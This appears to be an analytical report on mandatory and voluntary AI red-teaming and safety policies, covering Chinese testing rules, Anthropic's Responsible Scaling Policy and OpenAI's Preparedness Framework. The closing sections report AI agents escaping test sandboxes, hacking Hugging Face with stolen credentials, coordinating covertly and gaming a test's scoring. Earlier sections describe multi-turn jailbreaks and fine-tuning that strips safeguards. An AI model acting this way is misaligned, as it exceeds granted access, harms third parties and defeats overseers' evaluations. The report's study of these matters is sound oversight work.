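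Most companies offered no formal psychological support to staff who spent their days looking at violent or sexual material. At one company, men who found AI-generated pornography distressing moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

The group was small and included five university researchers, so these accounts can't describe the whole Chinese industry. The study also doesn't establish whether the keyword lists came from TC260's requirements or from another instruction.

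### Red-teaming by choice

Many people outside the laboratories that build the largest models now decide for themselves how carefully to test AI products. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product-management roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, and interviewed 25 product managers. Only 14.2% of those surveyed had done adversarial testing or red-teaming, the least common of the eight practices in the survey. About 20% had done none of the eight.

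Steps that one person could take with little effort were more common. Almost 47% had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, and 38% had asked about a model's data or limitations. Red-teaming takes skilled people and time, and it can delay a launch. One product manager said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". Another trusted that some other team had already approved the AI tools he used.

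The 14.2% figure doesn't measure how often AI developers red-team. Many of the respondents worked in retail, manufacturing or finance, and using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify for the survey. A shop's product manager who drafts emails with ChatGPT has little reason to red-team it. Some respondents may also have worked with specialists who did the testing.

The survey's most striking result is that the odds of a respondent having done adversarial testing were about 14 times as high where the organisation had a policy on generative AI, after allowing for the firm's size and industry. Odds are the share of people who did something divided by the share who didn't. If 3% of respondents without a policy had tested a model this way, an odds ratio of 14 would imply that about 30% of those with one had, which is roughly ten times the share, not 14 times.

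Only about 43 respondents had done any adversarial testing, so the estimate is imprecise. Firms with a policy probably also have more money and more AI products to test. Still, the estimate fits what the product managers said in interviews. One said that principles from leadership become "a mandate" for the people building the product, who would otherwise find it hard to slow down. Some of the red-teaming in this survey may therefore have been compulsory for employees even though it was optional for their companies. Smith and colleagues didn't ask whether the policies required red-teaming.

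University researchers are closer to true volunteers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts for attacking language models. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry, though the researchers had invited 16 people from industry. The study is therefore weak evidence about AI companies, but it is useful for learning what people test when they are fairly free to choose.

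Twenty of the 22 volunteers saw red-teaming as a search through an almost endless space of possible prompts, and many wanted to cover as much of it as they could, which is a more ambitious aim than checking a list. But 19 studied only single prompts, not conversations. One who did study conversations found that a model might refuse a direct question about building a bomb, then give detailed instructions after several messages that hid the purpose. Most of the volunteers would have missed the malware trick in the earlier example, as the question bank did.

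Ten of the 22 participants reused other people's datasets, including the definitions of harm built into them. One complained that a well-known collection of more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same actions in different words. None of the 22 had worked with experts outside computer science specifically on red-teaming, although one pointed out that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

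Personal interests and academic rewards also influenced the work. One researcher concentrated on illegal activities because he thought them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another disliked rewriting prompts because it contributed little to the technology. These preferences are reasonable, but if everyone shares them, harms that are dull or unfashionable to study may go untested. A compulsory list of harms to test can at least ensure that someone looks at them.

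A little evidence suggests that companies' private testing is more serious. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five people who had developed safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. Those in industry said they relied on internal red-teaming, user logs and user feedback for real decisions, not on published benchmarks. One thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign". Five interviews can't establish how thorough the private testing is, and outsiders rarely get to see it.

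### Narrow in different ways

These studies only partly support the idea that optional red-teaming is thorough but rare, while required red-teaming is common but narrow. Optional red-teaming seems rare among people who merely use AI in their products. It may be routine at large developers such as OpenAI, which also brings in outside red-teamers before release, but the survey wasn't designed to measure that.

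The bigger difference between required and voluntary red-teaming may be which risks go untested. China's standard requires companies to cover 31 risks, but a company can meet it with about ten sampled questions on some of them. A volunteer can spend a year on one weakness and learn far more about it, while ignoring most of the other risks.

It isn't clear how common proper testing is under the Chinese rules either. In the introduction to their translation of the 2025 standard, editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies often release new models. Companies can also assess themselves, and a high self-reported compliance rate may mean little, as with the 98% reported by Ontario's hospitals.

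The numbers are minimums, so a company can test more thoroughly. The danger is that a team will do only what is on its list, as apparently happened with the social media team that discussed only its assigned keywords. But without the list, that team might have done nothing or never existed. None of these studies measures how many companies cut back their own, more imaginative testing once an official minimum existed.

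### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Some critics doubt that red-teaming deserves much trust, even when a company does it voluntarily. "Security theatre" means measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, apply the idea to AI companies, drawing on a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues. The company usually decides which attackers to imagine, whom to hire as testers and how much to publish, so it can choose easy tests and still truthfully say it has red-teamed its model. Feffer and colleagues found that crowd-workers tended to test for the most obvious faults, that the experts came mostly from universities and AI companies, and that detailed reports on faults and repairs were not always available.

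Spelda and Stritecky also argue that no amount of testing could guarantee a model's safety, borrowing an argument about ordinary software. A program that makes 40 yes-or-no choices in a row has 2⁴⁰ possible paths, or about 1.1 trillion, so testers can check only a tiny sample. To infer the whole program's reliability from that sample, they have to assume, without knowing, how faults are distributed among the unchecked paths. A language model accepts almost any text, so its testers face at least as large a problem.

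Attackers can also modify the model itself. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo a model's safeguards. This is a problem for any rule that requires only one test before release, especially in China, where many developers let anyone download and modify their models.

Governments came to treat red-teaming as a way of making AI safe. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave it a prominent role, but Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. Spelda and Stritecky believe companies' safety practices helped persuade policymakers to accept imperfect testing as sufficient.

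Red-teaming can't prove a model safe, as critics point out, but it can find specific problems, so it isn't merely for show. It becomes misleading when a company or government claims that no problems remain because it fixed the ones it found.

The best argument for a required minimum is that known faults still hurt people. Unskilled attackers are most likely to try attacks that anyone can find online, and a model that once resisted such an attack may no longer do so after an update. The Chinese standard calls for companies to have a procedure for reassessing a model after important updates. A fixed question bank would also have covered the old attacks that the manager in Ren's study told his team to skip.

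Ren and colleagues complain that when defenders see a list of attacks in advance, they strengthen the system against exactly those attacks, and red-teamers who use the list then find little. This frustrates red-teamers, but strengthening the system is surely why the public would want a list. Their findings also suggest that pressure to invent new attacks can leave known weaknesses not thoroughly tested.

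A compulsory list also stops companies from leaving out privacy or discrimination when the results would embarrass them, which partly addresses the complaint that companies choose their own tests. But it gives much of the choice to a government, which may have its own priorities. China's list begins with subversion of the state and doesn't mention biological weapons by name.

This defence is weaker if companies can fail the minimum without consequences. Under TC260's 2024 rules, a company that fell short on some requirements could explain why, describe its plans to improve and report that it had "partially" met them. The document set no penalty for this. A company can also pass even if its model gave 100 harmful answers to 1,000 questions about known risks.

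Outsiders could check how well the rules work by attacking registered chatbots themselves, using questions like those in the official bank as well as long conversations or mixed languages, which the bank probably does not cover. If the chatbots resisted the familiar questions but failed against the other attacks, that would suggest the rules secure a minimum level of safety and do little beyond it. If they failed on the familiar questions too, the passing scores in their companies' reports would deserve very little trust.

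## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a company's own rule

Unlike China's testing minimum, which regulators set, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the company's own rule. Anthropic published it in September 2023, when no law required one, and has revised it eight times since. Because of the policy, many departments worked together on one difficult safeguard that they would probably have neglected otherwise. The policy worked less well where staff disagreed about what it required or saw no way to comply. In February 2026 the company dropped its implied promise to stop development if it couldn't meet its own conditions. Nearly everything outsiders know about the policy comes from Anthropic and its employees.

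### If-then rules and their purpose

The first version made conditional commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic was supposed to introduce stricter safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of the third version that it grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The first version described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail, but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until Anthropic had a better idea of what such capable models would be like.

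Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the policy as a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Read literally, this meant that the company had to stop training or deploying such models if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic hoped the policy would act as an internal "forcing function" by making important safeguards a requirement for launching a model, so that staff would do work they might otherwise put off. The company also hoped that rivals would copy the policy and that it would influence future laws. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

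Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *responsible scaling policy v3*, writes that the policy could push the company to meet a publicly declared standard because missing it would be embarrassing, and that this never depended on the commitments being unbreakable. METR's original proposal suggested an escape clause that would let a developer continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, as long as it admitted that its work was no longer safe.

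### The company's own list of lapses

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and published four ways it had fallen short. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

Two of the lapses were minor. One round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month deadline, and Anthropic says the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation. Testers also replaced the policy's placeholder autonomy tests with tasks they thought were better, without updating the policy, as one reading of an ambiguous passage required. This looks like a good-faith change, since the new tasks were meant to measure the same level of ability.

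The third lapse was more serious, because it affected what the tests could find. Some evaluations left out basic elicitation techniques. One of these is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. Another is best-of-N, in which testers give the model many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task on 5% of attempts. A single attempt has a 95% chance of missing this ability, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

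1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Anthropic disclosed the gaps in an internal report and thought it unlikely that they had hidden much ability.

The fourth lapse was that Anthropic's evaluations in one domain weren't designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer" the policy called for, and the company relied on rough predictions instead. This buffer is a safety margin, meant to ensure that tests give a warning while a model is still well short of the danger threshold. If a model that passes would stay below the threshold until it had scaled up sixfold, and the next test is due after a fourfold increase, the model will still be below the threshold at that test. Without the margin, a model could pass one test and become dangerous long before the next.

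Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk, which was probably true of the models it had in 2024. Its list of lapses is more believable than Ontario's 98% compliance figure, because the company had little to gain from inventing failures. But Anthropic chose what to count, and the list doesn't show what share of the evaluations omitted those techniques, so readers can't tell from it how closely Anthropic followed its policy overall.

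### From three months to six

Anthropic concluded from its review that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed to track its compliance better. Version 2.0 lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also replaced some specific instructions, such as using 1% of computing power on elicitation, with general ones, such as matching the effort a real attacker might make.

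The longer interval was arguably a sound adaptation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month deadline had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. If the essential purpose of an evaluation is to find a dangerous ability in time, four careful rounds over two years may well achieve more than eight rushed ones. A full assessment was also due after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which measures the resources behind a model and accounts for better algorithms. A much larger model therefore wouldn't have to wait six months.

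One reason to call the change dilution is its size. A three-day overrun is a poor reason to allow three extra months, and a short grace period would have solved the problem. Another is that the company wrote the rule, broke it, judged the breach harmless and then relaxed the rule. Even if every step was reasonable, a company that wanted an easier rule would have done the same. The changelog gives no figures to show that the tests improved.

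The loss of the safety margin is harder to defend. A longer gap between tests requires a wider margin, but version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure while lengthening the gap. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't good enough to predict a precise margin. That seems true, and a margin that can't be measured offers no protection. But if testers don't know how close a model is to the threshold, the cautious response is to test it more often.

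The longer interval was therefore probably reasonable by itself, but together with the missing margin it weakened the policy. Later versions partly fixed this by linking the company's risk assessments to events as well as dates. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

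### How one declared goal moved many departments

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer adequately show that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. These safeguards had to withstand jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to do what its developer has tried to prevent. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

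Karnofsky believes the company would not have built such strong defences without something very much like the RSP. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers then had to fit them into the systems that serve customers and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with complaints about harmless requests being blocked, decided which customers could have exemptions, and made sure that partner companies offering the models ran the same checks. Many of these people were busy with other priorities and had their own views on what was dangerous.

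The RSP gave the departments involved one declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, met with them regularly. Anthropic also published a report explaining how it met the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed weakening a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

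People who cared about a safeguard could use official authority to get help from colleagues who cared less, as happened in some English intensive care units. Karnofsky isn't sure Anthropic should have put so much effort into the defences. Nine months after activating them, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

### A security standard with two meanings

ASL-3 also required the company to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can try to remove its safeguards. Karnofsky credits the policy with prompting a concerted effort on security, much of which went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems. He thinks these limits were a fairly good bet but fears they drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.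 The same worry arose about England's MRSA targets.

Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard required protection against skilled employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky considers such protection unrealistic in the time available. If the standard excluded those employees, he believes the company probably met it even without the new controls. Because staff disagreed about what the standard required, nobody could measure how faithfully the company followed it.

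In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's influence. The company reasoned that weapons risks came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic lowered the standard to a level it could already meet.

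### Pressure at the higher thresholds

The next thresholds concerned models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme or dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to mean the company would then have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers. The research organisation RAND has judged that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

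Karnofsky saw no way to comply in time except to pause development, perhaps for years, or do something with much the same effect. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Teams could gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the thresholds were further off than they looked. He concludes that a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record.

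The thresholds also affected how people judged the models. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, its policy would require a unilateral pause or slowdown, which could badly damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Ontario's nurses faced the same problem on a much smaller scale when they recorded whether a checklist was complete.

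An entry on Anthropic's policy page from 10 February 2026 shows how much such pressure could matter. The company had determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, a sensible precaution given the uncertainty.

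More generally, Karnofsky expects that when a safeguard is very burdensome and appears to achieve little, the people responsible will meet its letter instead of its spirit. Such a safeguard may also divert safety-minded staff from more useful work and turn others against safety in general. His argument is close to a theory of ritual compliance, and it fits the Australian miners' safety cards. However, he presents ritual compliance as a danger and gives no clear example of it among Anthropic's staff. The problems he describes at the company are confusion, lost urgency and pressure on judgment.

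Karnofsky is also defending his own work. He began pushing for a new policy in February 2025, a month after he joined full-time, and led the rewrite. His admission that staff misunderstood the security standard is fairly credible because it doesn't flatter the company. His account of the pressure is less clearly against his interest, because it is one of his main reasons for changing the policy. Engineers in other departments might remember the same period differently.

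### Version 3.0 and later changes

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do from what it thought the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards became recommendations for the industry, and the company no longer promised to follow them if other developers did not. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

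The rewrite added two public documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, safeguards and related work, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments". In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, the company assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The reports cover all its publicly released models and some it uses only internally.

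| Version | Effective | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced if-then commitments and AI Safety Levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Lengthened the testing interval, made methods less specific and added a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split the AI research threshold in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
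| 3.0 | February 2026 | Added the Roadmap and Risk Reports and dropped the implied commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and its own freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
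| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold again and limited who must see unredacted Risk Reports |

Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. The company handles legal requirements in separate documents, such as its Frontier Compliance Framework.

Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is about to build a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival at that level can make such an argument, it must match their safeguards before going ahead. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. Karnofsky sees these clauses mainly as a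 signal of intentions.

### Broken promises and self-grading

Critics see the rewrite as a broken promise, arguing that a commitment to stop is valuable only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew this one before it had to stop. The company had called the policy a public commitment, and Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One critic, quoted in a comment on Karnofsky's post, had expected the company to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to be shirking responsibility for the lack of regulation.

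Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always kept the right to revise the policy, including where rivals didn't make similar commitments. He also thinks a company that never intended to pause would have abandoned the promise as soon as it mattered. That prediction may be right, but it also means the old promise protected the public much less than it seemed to.

Another objection to Karnofsky's argument about pressure is that, if severe consequences make people reluctant to report that a threshold has been crossed, the company could give the decision to someone with less to lose instead of removing the consequences. Microsoft's security lifecycle partly did this by giving product teams an adviser from outside the team. Karnofsky thinks outside review could be very valuable, but says that Anthropic had almost no experience of it and that suitable, impartial reviewers were hard to find. Version 3.0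 required outside review only for models that crossed the AI research threshold, and only when the company had removed important information from the public report.

Otherwise Anthropic largely grades itself, since it sets the Roadmap's goals and reports whether it has met them. Some goals were easy to meet. By April 2026 the company had completed a goal to launch ambitious security research projects, which it could do whether or not the projects led anywhere. A more demanding goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company achieved this with an automated system on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. This goal is more meaningful because it requires a result, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

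The Risk Reports at least expose the company's reasoning to criticism. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on limitations, including the possibility that models detect tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, though this is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gives a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It values the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, and thinks the net effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and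 how others react.

### How employees can report a breach

Employees are better placed than outsiders to notice when the company breaks its own rule. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, they can report a suspected breach, anonymously or by name, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. The company must investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the Board every quarter, but it can choose whether to tell the public. An internal rule that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach.

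Anthropic's reporting channels could work like the nurses' phone line in Michigan, where the threat of a call was enough to make doctors follow the steps. They might also help engineers who care about the policy defend it against a manager in a hurry. But a nurse could see whether a doctor had skipped a step, whereas an engineer has a harder time reporting a breach when the company has replaced a requirement with a goal it is free to change.

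Version 3.4 also reduced most employees' access to Risk Reports. Anthropic previously had to share unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with a few redactions. The company cites security and its own growth as reasons. About once a year, it must also hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the main procedures, but not whether those procedures improved safety.

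### The AI research threshold in autumn 2026

Events in late 2026 gave the new policy its first serious test. One way to meet the AI research threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have brought before. The policy gives an example in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress
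doubled pace: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with access to the private version, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. That is so close to 2 that small differences in method could decide whether the models had crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

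METR knew the subject well but was not entirely detached, since it had helped invent this kind of policy. Anthropic could also remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the reviewers could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

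On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it still didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold. The compulsory outside review applies to models that the company concludes have met it, so the announcement may not have triggered a review.

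The announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest once a finding no longer required a pause. It also counts against the suspicion that Anthropic had revised the threshold in April and July to avoid ever meeting it. But METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company selling shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors. These outside pressures may explain the announcement just as well as the new policy does.

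Anthropic then slowed down without a clear obligation to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for going more slowly. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

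Anthropic therefore still delayed its work for safety after dropping the implied commitment. But six weeks is far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old requirements might take, and the company's leaders can end a voluntary delay whenever they like. Calls for new laws were also growing at the time, so the leaders had more than one reason to show restraint.

### A company's rule and an engineer's order

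From outside, the RSP looks like the clearest case of a practice that people adopted for themselves. Anthropic had no legal duty to write it, and some employees evidently cared about it a great deal. Karnofsky thinks such policies depend mostly on employees who care about them, and that a company without such employees can produce perfunctory documents.

Most of the people whose help ASL-3 needed had not written it. An engineer whose job was to keep Claude fast had to add classifiers that slowed it down, because the company had set a goal and an executive was checking progress. Karnofsky expects the new Roadmap to work similarly, since missing a goal would embarrass the company and annoy its leaders, and "performance reviews will reflect this". These are ordinary ways for management to enforce a mandate, and Microsoft also uses performance reviews for security.

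That engineer may have come to regard the classifiers as her own work, or she may have resented them as much as some English intensive care staff resented Matching Michigan. No published survey shows which reaction was more common. The company wrote the RSP itself, which shows that its leaders chose the policy, but only the engineers' views and behaviour could show whether they had local ownership of it.

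## OpenAI's release testing under its own Preparedness Framework

OpenAI also wrote its own safety rules before any law required them. In 2024 and 2025, some of the people who did its testing complained to reporters that launch dates had reduced the time for tests. Then in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers during a test, and OpenAI began to monitor its agents much more widely. The complaints suggest that companies weaken voluntary safety practices when a product is due, though the wider monitoring suggests they can also expand them. OpenAI had started extending the monitoring before outside investigators published anything, so it is hard to know how much credit the investigators deserve.

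### Who tests, who advises and who decides

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and revised it in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a separate document on its legal duties, but OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical ones also need them during development.

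OpenAI's staff run automated tests on every model the framework covers. They are supposed to give the model the best available tools and use a version that almost never refuses a request, because refusals may conceal what a model can do. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, which can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

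The advisers therefore can't stop a release if the leadership disagrees, much as Microsoft's executives could overrule its security reviewers. The deep dives seem more likely to be affected by a deadline than the automated tests, since they take longer and happen only if someone asks for them. OpenAI says it relies on automated tests because it now releases models more often.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the second version clearer than the first and better on the risks of using models inside the company. But it objected that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This objection seems fair, since safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk and the company decides what is sufficient.

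### If a rival releases a dangerous model

OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The argument rests on marginal risk, the extra harm that OpenAI's model would cause. Suppose 100 attackers want to misuse that model, and a rival releases an equally capable one with no safeguards. If 95 of them can use the rival's model instead, OpenAI's safeguards stop only the other five.

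Before it makes such a change, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also has to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described the clause as a sign of growing competitive pressure. Anthropic later made some of its commitments depend on competitors too.

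Being more careful than the rival is an easy condition to meet, because the rival is by definition careless. A company could meet it by being the second least careful developer, which is roughly what the Chinese e-commerce firm was aiming for. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The duty to announce the change is probably more useful, since outsiders could then at least dispute the change.

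### What outside red-teamers can change

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) states that they can be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms. The company chooses them to suit the model. For GPT-4 it prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the risk of models acting autonomously, whereas for DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias.

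OpenAI's teams usually choose the first list of topics for outside testers, because they know how they built the model and have seen its early results. The testers can widen or narrow the list. Some receive open-ended instructions, while others test set topics and record each prompt, the model's response and how risky they think the response is. They may get an early model without safeguards, to see what it can do, or a nearly finished one, to see whether the safeguards work.

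OpenAI has changed its safeguards in response to red-teamers' findings. Testers of DALL-E found that they could get sexually explicit pictures by asking for things that merely looked like the banned content, and OpenAI strengthened its defences before release. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, so OpenAI built safeguards against this and a test for it. OpenAI also used red-teamers' prompts to generate many more automatically, so that it could easily repeat the tests on later models.

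This red-teaming is considerably more than a formality, though Ahmad and colleagues work for OpenAI and chose the examples. In none of the examples did a red-teamer stop or delay a launch. Under the Preparedness Framework, outsiders test dangerous abilities only if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testing is "available and feasible". Ahmad and colleagues themselves write that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks that red-teamers find.

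### Reports that testing time shrank

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure so that GPT-4o could launch in May. Its sources were three people who asked not to be named for fear of retaliation. One complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests said that the tests had taken about a week and that this was enough time, but conceded that it wasn't the best way to do them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

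In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had only days to assess new models, down from months. GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023, and one person who worked on it said that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Some testers had less than a week to assess the o3 model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well.

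Both papers relied largely on anonymous sources, and unhappy testers are more likely to talk to a journalist than satisfied ones. But the two reports, published nine months apart, agree, and an OpenAI employee partly confirmed the complaint in the first. Deadlines probably did reduce the time for testing at least sometimes.

It is harder to say whether this made the tests worse. Existing automated tests can be rerun overnight, so a fall from months to days doesn't necessarily mean that the company checks less. But automated tests mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues value human red-teamers most when a model can do something new and nobody yet knows what to measure. A one-week test would probably have missed a problem that took people two months to find in GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published how long testers had with each model or what they found late,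 so outsiders can't tell how often shorter tests have missed such problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well unreleased models could attack software, using agents that were supposed to run in sandboxes, computing environments cut off from the internet and from one another. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

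OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July and let three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work in its offices for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept it. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to get the answers, whereas METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

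OpenAI could redact the investigators' report, but beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that, apart from the redactions they noted, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. The investigators studied what the agents did, so their work reveals less about the managers and engineers who set up the test.

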